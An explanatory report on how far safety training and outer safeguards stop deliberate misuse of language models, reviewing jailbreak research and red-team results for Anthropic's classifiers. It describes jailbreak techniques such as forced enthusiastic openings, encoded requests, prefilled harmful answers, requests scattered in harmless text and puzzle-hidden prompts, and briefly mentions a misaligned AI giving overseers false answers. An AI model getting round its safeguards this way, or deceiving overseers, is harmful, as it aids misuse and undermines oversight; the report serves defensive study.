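# How far safety training can prevent deliberate misuse of AI systems

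## What do AI developers do to prevent misuse, and who tries to get round it?

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid misuse in their terms of service. They also train the models to refuse harmful requests, add filters and monitoring, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures help, but they sometimes fail. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving even well-known and plainly harmful help, such as instructions for committing a crime.

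### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called weights or parameters) that together turn one piece of text into another. Developers set these numbers in stages. During pretraining, the model processes an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

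The resulting base model has learned a good deal about chemistry, programming and medicine, and something about fraud and weapons, and it has no built-in tendency to withhold any of it. Developers can remove some dangerous material from the training text beforehand, but not all of it. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Text about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccine research, but could also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. A model may also work out some of the removed information from harmless sources.

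The next step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Like pretraining, it adjusts the model's weights, but it takes far less computation. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images to make it better at reading them. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers usually combine several methods to do this.

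The simplest training method is imitation. People write or select good answers to a range of requests, including polite refusals of the harmful ones, and developers train the model to reproduce them. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, explains that a developer may use thousands of such requests. Developers hope the model will learn from these to recognise other forbidden requests, since nobody can list them all in advance.

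A more elaborate method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Stamos, 2026), describes a cheaper variant that trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model.

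Written principles can replace most of the human judges. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its version constitutional AI. The model produces several answers, and an AI evaluator scores them against a document that sets out how the model should behave. This scales to millions of examples and spares people from reading much unpleasant material. But, as Stamos points out, any blind spot in the document or the evaluator carries over into the trained model.

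Each of these methods rewards or discourages behaviour but largely leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place. They also make the model less useful, because a model trained to be cautious will refuse some people who have good reasons for asking. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* already noted this problem in the period of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Safeguards outside the model

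Safety training changes the model itself. Developers add other safeguards around it:

- Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that label requests or answers as harmful or not and can block them.
- Monitoring looks for signs of misuse across whole conversations and accounts, including patterns that no single message would reveal.
- Account enforcement starts with warnings and slower service and ends with a ban.
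- Access limits reserve risky capabilities for users whom the developer has vetted, or keep a new model within a small group at first.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that can block an answer but more often trigger extra instructions that steer it somewhere safer. For some kinds of use, Anthropic's monitoring system also summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries. This helps it detect misuse such as automated influence campaigns, where each message looks harmless and the pattern shows only across many of them.

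Vetting can also widen access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, security professionals and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, so the default settings don't have to suit their work. The policy also prohibits jailbreaking (prompting a system in a way that gets it past its safeguards) without the company's permission. It bars banned users from returning under another account, though how well this rule works depends on whether the company can recognise them.

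Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals, of which about 1,500 succeeded. The figure is now old, and because it counts accounts, it doesn't show how many people held them or how many of those people opened new ones after being banned.

Developers layer these safeguards to provide defence in depth. An attacker must get past several imperfect safeguards, and the next may not share the weakness of the last. An Anthropic spokesperson made this argument to The New York Times. Experts in the same article were less confident about monitoring, because a company has to watch an enormous volume of traffic and does not want to lock out legitimate customers.

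### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these outer safeguards depend on the developer running the model. People can use a closed model only through the developer's or a partner's service, so every request passes through computers where the company can filter, record or refuse it. If a new jailbreak appears, the developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. There are good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine the model properly, poorer institutions can build on work they could never have paid for, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the downloaded copy comes without the developer's monitoring or account bans. Stamos puts the contrast starkly: closed models have defence in depth, while open-weight models have only their safety training, and whoever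 holds the weights can remove it. (A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can add classifiers of its own. Someone who means harm will not.)

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can take copies down, but that this hinders casual bad actors much more than motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. They estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a safeguard that works only on closed models mostly delays misuse.

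The distinction between open and closed models isn't absolute. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service, where it can screen the training examples. Thieves could also turn a closed model into something like an open one by stealing its weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### When the user is the problem

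This report is about misuse, which is only one of the ways AI can do harm, and the others need different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack a power grid. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving overseers convincing answers that it knows to be false. The two can mix, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it.

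Solving misalignment would not also solve misuse, and might make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from a common definition, on which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A system that does this faithfully will also pursue a malicious goal if the person in charge of it has one. It will be more useful for that purpose than a misaligned system, because carrying out a careful plan requires a tool that reliably follows instructions. Their argument concerns hypothetical future systems that outperform people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They allow that a milder form of the same tension might exist in today's systems, and hold that some approaches to alignment need not increase the danger of misuse.

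The phrase "designers or users" is difficult to apply to current models because the two usually want the same thing, but not always. Misuse begins when they want different things, and safety training is an attempt to make the model do what the developer wants in those cases.

### Who tries, and how hard

The people who test these safeguards vary widely. Many are merely curious. They have seen a trick online and want to know if it works, but don't plan to use the answer. For classifying the rest, a useful scale is the one that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew up in January 2024 for computer intrusion. At the bottom are opportunists with novice skills, including petty cyber criminals, hacktivists and less able hackers for hire. In the middle are organised crime groups, capable states and the companies that sell to those states. They are skilled and have firm intentions, but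 their resources are limited. At the top are highly capable states, which have expertise in both AI and intrusion and plenty of money.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into computer systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced operations to stay with states that can fine-tune models or build their own. Those states don't strictly need anyone else's chatbot, but using one can still be convenient. The Star reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

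Discussions of AI safeguards often conclude that a determined person will get through. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs an AI security company, says in The Star: "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort." A bypass that takes so little effort doesn't require unusual determination, so almost anyone could use it.

Attackers vary in how much time, money and expertise they will spend, and in how far they will risk losing accounts or being identified. A safeguard that takes an evening to defeat will stop most of the curious and many opportunists. One that takes a specialist several weeks will also stop many criminals, unless a single success is worth a great deal to them or somebody has already posted a method online. Developers have begun to take these differences into account. The Frontier Model Forum describes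 surveys in which experts estimate how adversaries vary in their resources and in their willingness to spend time getting round a safeguard. Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams, the people a developer authorises to attack its own system, extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than they can.

### Three routes to misuse

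The best-known way to get round safeguards is through the prompt. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for a wording, disguise or context that keeps it from refusing as it was trained to. With a closed model, the attacker must also evade the classifiers and avoid being banned. This method requires no access to the weights and sometimes no technical skill, since successful jailbreaks circulate publicly, although some people keep theirs secret so that the developer will not fix the weakness.

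Someone who can retrain a model has less need for cleverly worded prompts. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning on different examples can teach it to comply. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, because attackers can work in private and keep trying until they succeed, but it also arises wherever a developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

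The remaining route is to ask for things the model is allowed to provide and put them to bad use, which requires breaking no safeguard. Sometimes one answer is enough, because a program that tests a network for weaknesses is as useful to an intruder as to the network's owner. Sometimes the person splits a harmful project into many small requests, each reasonable by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) deals with this second pattern and argues for defences that track a user across sessions. These defences assume that the provider can link activity to a stable account, so the paper suggests making throwaway identities harder to obtain, for example through stronger identity or payment checks.

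How much safety training can help depends on the route to misuse. A jailbreak directly attacks the trained refusal, so better training should make it harder, but the questions are how much harder and for whom. Retraining tries to undo the refusal with the same method the developer used to create it, and it is far from obvious that any refusal can survive this. When the model was supposed to give every answer the misuser asks for, there is no refusal to defeat, and making the model refuse more would also affect legitimate users. In each case, how much can safety training reasonably be expected to do, and how much has to come from other safeguards?

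## Why does safety training leave gaps that a determined user can find?

Developers use examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can phrase a harmful request in far more ways than any set of examples covers. People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release, and developers have trained against them ever since. There is good evidence that gaps remain both because developers haven't done enough of this training and because the method has limits that more of it won't remove.

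### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) hypothesised that safety training leaves these gaps for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much later work starts from this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that puts them in conflict. One class of attack tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the model's training text, so the model tends to carry on and answer. Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, and it worked on 22% of them. It worked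 on 6% when they replaced the enthusiastic phrase with a plain greeting.

Mismatched generalisation means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. During pretraining a model learns rare languages, computer encodings and odd formats, and safety training probably includes no refusals in most of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted one attack that used encoded requests, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4, a more capable model, could read it and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests.

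Most of the simple tricks usually failed, but combining them worked much better. The best combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the 32 requests. For every request, at least one attack succeeded against GPT-4 and at least one against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude refused under every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training didn't help against other kinds of attack.

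These success rates are for models from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. They could confirm their two proposed causes only indirectly because the models were closed.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, ran a cleaner test of mismatched generalisation on newer models. They rewrote questions using a simple, reversible rule that changes how text looks but keeps its meaning, and taught each model the rule through examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Refusals survived the rewriting less well than the ability to do school mathematics, which suggests that safety training had not taught the models to recognise harmful meaning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 percentage points on three tests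 of knowledge and reasoning, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0% to 12%. Neither result involved any change to the model's weights.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at first failed every rewritten question and gave no harmful answers. After fine-tuning, it could read the rewritten text and answered 74.3% of the harmful requests in that form, compared with 13.3% in plain English. This result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data included some harmful examples.

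The hypothesis has therefore held up well, at least for unusual inputs of this kind. But the gap was much smaller in Claude than in Gemini, which suggests developers have some control over its size. Other researchers have refined the idea. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by the kinds of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether a model that resists certain attacks individually also resists them combined, on the theory that its safety training included nothing like the combination.

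*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) formalizes the problem of competing objectives by treating a model as an analytic (very smooth) function of its input. If two such functions agree exactly throughout even a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected space around it. A single model therefore can't follow a safety rule exactly on harmful inputs and a different helpfulness rule exactly on benign ones. The proof only covers exact agreement, so it doesn't rule out a model that comes very close to following both rules, which may be good enough.

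### Safety training that fades after the first few words

The attack with the enthusiastic opening shows that the first words of an answer matter, and Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how much in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and what it has written so far.

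Qi and colleagues took two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and compared the base version of each with its safety-trained version. They fed both versions 330 harmful requests, each with a ready-made harmful answer, and checked at every position how differently the two versions predicted the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions give to token t, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two versions give every token the same probability. D was far higher over the first few tokens of an answer than over later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment.

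They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting the base models' answers with a stock refusal phrase. This cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

Safety training is fragile when it mainly makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose training cuts the first probability to one in 10,000 but leaves the second at 90%. The model will almost never give the answer unless the user supplies the first token, in which case it will give the rest 90% of the time.

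Ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for training don't write half a bomb recipe followed by a refusal. When a developer instead rewards the model's own answers, nearly all of its answers to harmful requests soon start with a refusal, so the model gets little training on the later parts of harmful answers.

Some services let users write the opening of a model's answer, and anyone running an open-weight model can do the same. When five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output in 42.1% of cases. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compared 32 open-weight and 8 commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, still lists user-written openings as a risk.

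Qi and colleagues then tried to extend safety training further into the response. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, sometimes after as many as 100 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with harmless requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
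| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for how the model picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety gains are large for 256 examples. But the optimised-text attack still worked almost one time in five, and all of these attacks predate the deeper training, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training.

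### Newer attempts to go deeper

Models often have the internal information they need to stop a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer goes on. The separation is clearest when researchers interrupt the answer with the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A developer can check the activity at that marker and stop a harmful answer at any point.

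Other work changes the training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. It also reports that the models resisted supplied openings better. The three safest open-weight models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* were all reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

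Safety training can also be shallow in that refusals may depend on a tiny part of the network. Researchers have found that switching off a few thousand neurons, the network's individual units, can remove a model's refusals and leave its other abilities almost intact. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off these neurons during fine-tuning, so that the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. Across four models, this cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%, including attacks that work through the prompt alone. They did not address attacks by harmful fine-tuning.

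Progress is slower when researchers start from a strong method. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions, most of them unrelated to safety, to teach them to look for hidden premises. Adding this training to the best existing safety method lowered the average success rate of attacks from 17.40% to 15.05%. The results can also be uneven. On a test built from jailbreaks, a separate checking model flagged 83% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary safety training left that figure at 83%. Safety training combined with the trick questions lowered it to 73%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 4.8% to 8.4%.

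Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers might need to build in human values from pretraining onwards. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) takes up that approach but still describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge. The 2026 results support that judgement, since each method clearly helps against the attacks in its own tests but none stops them all.

### If a behaviour is possible, can a prompt bring it out?

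Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under three main assumptions, some prompt will bring back the unwanted behaviour, however rare it has become.

- **A mixture.** The probabilities that the model gives to whole texts are a weighted sum of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The weight α, the share of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt, is greater than zero.
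- **Lasting bad behaviour.** On a scale from −1 to +1, the bad part's sentences average no more than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first.
- **Lasting difference.** In text drawn from the bad part, each further sentence is on average more probable under the bad part than under the good one. The logarithm of the ratio exceeds some fixed β > 0, however long the text grows.

The proof then works like the updating of odds on evidence. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

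α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies these odds by about e^β, which adds about β to their logarithm. Under the theorem, a prompt of (1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences can push the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any margin ε > 0, however small.

Suppose a behaviour has a prior weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt shifts the log-odds towards it by 0.5. The log-odds start at about −13.8 and reach zero, or even odds, after about 28 sentences. About ten sentences later, the behaviour's weight exceeds 99%. If much better training made the behaviour a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, reaching even odds would take about 55 sentences. The attacker's prompt would only need to be twice as long, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

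Other precautions also only slightly increase how much the attacker has to write. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker in this example needs about 14 more sentences.

#### Do real models fit the assumptions?

One can always write a model's probabilities as a mixture, but it is a substantial claim about the model that one part of the mixture keeps behaving badly and stays different from the rest. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model behave badly after about three sentences. They estimated that α, the bad part's weight in the mixture, ranged from roughly one in 66 million to one in ten trillion, but each sentence shifted the log-odds towards the bad part by 5 to 20, which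 more than made up for its low weight.

The shift per sentence was also about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the base model. The researchers conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

The experiments tested for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can display in one sentence. Useful help with a serious crime may run to pages and has to be correct. The theorem applies only to the next sentence a model writes. It also concerns how a model tends to behave, so the prompts it guarantees can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Deeper training might also weaken the assumption that bad behaviour lasts, since it teaches a model to return to refusing after a harmful start. How far it does so in current commercial models is an open question.

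#### Would shorter prompts or monitoring help?

Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. In the worked case, a cap of 20 sentences would leave the bad part with a weight of about 2%, so someone who could keep trying would succeed within about fifty attempts on average. At the measured rate of three sentences, the cap would have to be so low that it would rule out many ordinary questions.

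An attacker who splits the prompt into many short messages has to write more text in total, because the model's own refusals become part of the conversation and count as evidence for the good part. According to a further theorem in the same paper, the refusals delay the attack's success but don't prevent it.

Monitoring is a better way around the theorem's limit. The theorem describes a model with fixed weights that answers whatever it receives, so it doesn't cover a classifier that cuts the conversation off or a company that closes the account. A monitor has plenty to detect in a build-up of 28 sentences, but much less in three.

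### Can a weaker filter catch everything?

Classifiers have to be fast and use little compute because they run on every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that this constraint leaves a gap. Their argument uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that locks a message quickly but requires a set amount of computation to unlock it.

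An attacker can lock a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computing time to solve, and hide the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording can encode the puzzle. The model has enough computing time to recover the request and carry it out, but a filter that uses much less can't solve the puzzle or tell that the prompt contains one. Assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, such a filter can stop all these prompts only by blocking innocent ones too.

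A separate theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, including those with more computing power than the model. It applies only when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues prove that a model exists for which every prompt filter that runs faster than the model fails. They constructed that model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. In defence of the theorem, they note that programmers regarded a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any present chatbot would decode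 and obey a harmful request hidden in a puzzle. The theorem also doesn't establish how many ordinary harmful requests a filter will miss, and it doesn't cover safeguards that read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone.

The problem already exists in a simpler form, since a classifier can't flag a harmful request written in an encoding it can't read. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But the closer a classifier comes to the model's sophistication, the more it costs to run.

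Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a limit of this kind in real models. As they gave filters more attempts to pick a safe answer, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harm by keywords, which can flag harmless answers and miss dangerous ones. The remaining rate may therefore partly reflect errors in the measure.

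### What NIST said in June 2026

In an announcement on 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that "a fixed set of guardrails placed on AI is not universally robust" when attackers keep adapting what they type. Press coverage gave the impression that the US government had ruled out robustness altogether. CybersecAsia, for example, reported that NIST "argues robustness is mathematically impossible".

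The word "fixed" matters because the announcement's practical advice is for developers to keep updating their safeguards. But NIST also made the stronger claim reported in the press, writing that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. The announcement publicises a journal paper by one NIST scientist, Apostol Vassilev. It isn't a technical standard, and it reports no tests of actual systems.

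*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's discovery that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a program that checks proofs, and constructs a true statement that the guardrail can't verify, of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". He concludes that whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

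That last step is doubtful. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining this. The paper even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A system that refused every request would also have a fixed set of guardrails, and no prompt would get past them. But it would be useless, so a convincing proof needs a condition on how useful the system must remain. Ball and colleagues include one by requiring their filter to let innocent prompts through.

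Vassilev extends his theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but he points out that there are still far too many for anyone to test them all.

NIST's advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, which is more modest than complete robustness but much more useful.

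### Which limits are proved?

Mathematicians have proved that some prompt will overcome the safety training of any model that meets Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, and that some possible models would defeat every filter that runs much faster than they do. Neither result gives the probability that a particular person will get past a particular product's safeguards.

Shallow alignment and poor coverage of unusual inputs have appeared in several model families, so developers should expect them in new models too. But they are not inevitable, and Qi and colleagues greatly reduced shallow alignment with a few hundred training examples.

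The rest is engineering: how deep the training goes, how capable a classifier the developer will pay for, how many harmless requests the developer is willing to refuse, and how quickly it repairs a gap. Theorems don't rule out large improvements such as that of Qi and colleagues, who cut an attack's success rate from 57% to 4.5%. A developer also can't use a theorem to work out how much time, money or skill an attacker would need to exploit the remaining gaps.

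## How hard is it to get past the safeguards of a closed model?

Testers measure how hard a closed model's safeguards are to break by attacking a working system and recording how many hours, attempts or dollars it takes. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards research team says the question to ask is how much effort a jailbreak takes. Jailbreaking the best-protected systems used to take minutes and now takes an expert many hours. Other leading models can still be broken by an automated search costing a few hundred dollars.

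Most of this testing concerns universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. A jailbreak that produces only one answer is much less useful to an untrained person attempting a long technical process, because they need many correct answers and can't check them.

### From the request to the ban

Suppose a user of a closed model disguises a request for help with a chemical weapon. An input classifier checks the prompt first. If it detects the purpose, the user gets a refusal and the main model never starts an answer. If it doesn't, the prompt reaches the model, which may refuse because of its safety training. If the model begins to answer, an output classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence.

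The remaining safeguards, monitoring of stored conversations and account bans, act after the model has answered. A ban can't take back an answer that the user has already copied, but failed attempts can also lead to a ban. A person who needs hundreds of attempts to find a working prompt produces hundreds of suspicious requests. Authorised testers generally don't run this risk, so their results mostly measure the safeguards that act before and during the answer.

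### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and an output classifier from a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and rephrases these samples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and generates new samples.

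The output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. This lets the user read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws), to attack a prototype. They estimate that 183 took an active part. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all ten. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted one, even counting answers with only half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got answers at full detail to six questions, using several methods.

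One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a mistake in the software around it let up to 128 more tokens reach users.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version that needed less computation and focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests, but it had not faced the thousands of hours of human attack that the prototype had withstood. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its bug bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak.

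The researchers also took a sample of prompts from the human trial and ran them against different sets of safeguards.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training made very little difference here, but the prompts came from people who were trying to defeat it. It would do better against someone who simply asks. The figure in the first row is low because many participants had changed the questions so much to evade the classifiers that even an unprotected model gave them little of value.

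### Do the layers fail together?

Multiple layers of safeguards help more when they miss different attacks. Suppose a system has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

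Attackers look for a prompt that defeats every layer of safeguards at once, such as a request in an encoding that no classifier in the system can read. They can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after the twentieth blocked request would cut that chance to about 2%, unless the person opens another account.

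Layers that work in different ways should have fewer weaknesses in common. Anthropic's next system provides some evidence for this.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design because neither of its classifiers checked the whole conversation. One scatters a harmful request through a longer harmless text, so the input classifier doesn't recognise it. The other gets the model to answer in disguised terms that look harmless to the output classifier, which checks only the answer.

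The obvious fix is a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier. It made attacks harder but cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which checks everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads only to a second check.

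In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity as the model writes. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

On red-team prompts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. Both results are what one would expect if the probe makes different mistakes from a text classifier, even though it learned from the same kind of training examples.

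Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version, again with questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
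| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage system | 28 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The fall in cost is large and well supported. The evidence that each version was also harder to break is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with the 3.7 expected at the 2025 design's rate. But a system no better than the 2025 design would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

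The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and the only vulnerability found took 30 hours to find. No method got the system to answer all eight questions at half detail. The two-stage system had passed the same test, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme of this size can evidently miss weaknesses that better-equipped specialists find.

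### False alarms and the safety margin

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 would be harmful, and the classifier would block 95 of them. It would also block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 105 for each harmful one it blocks.

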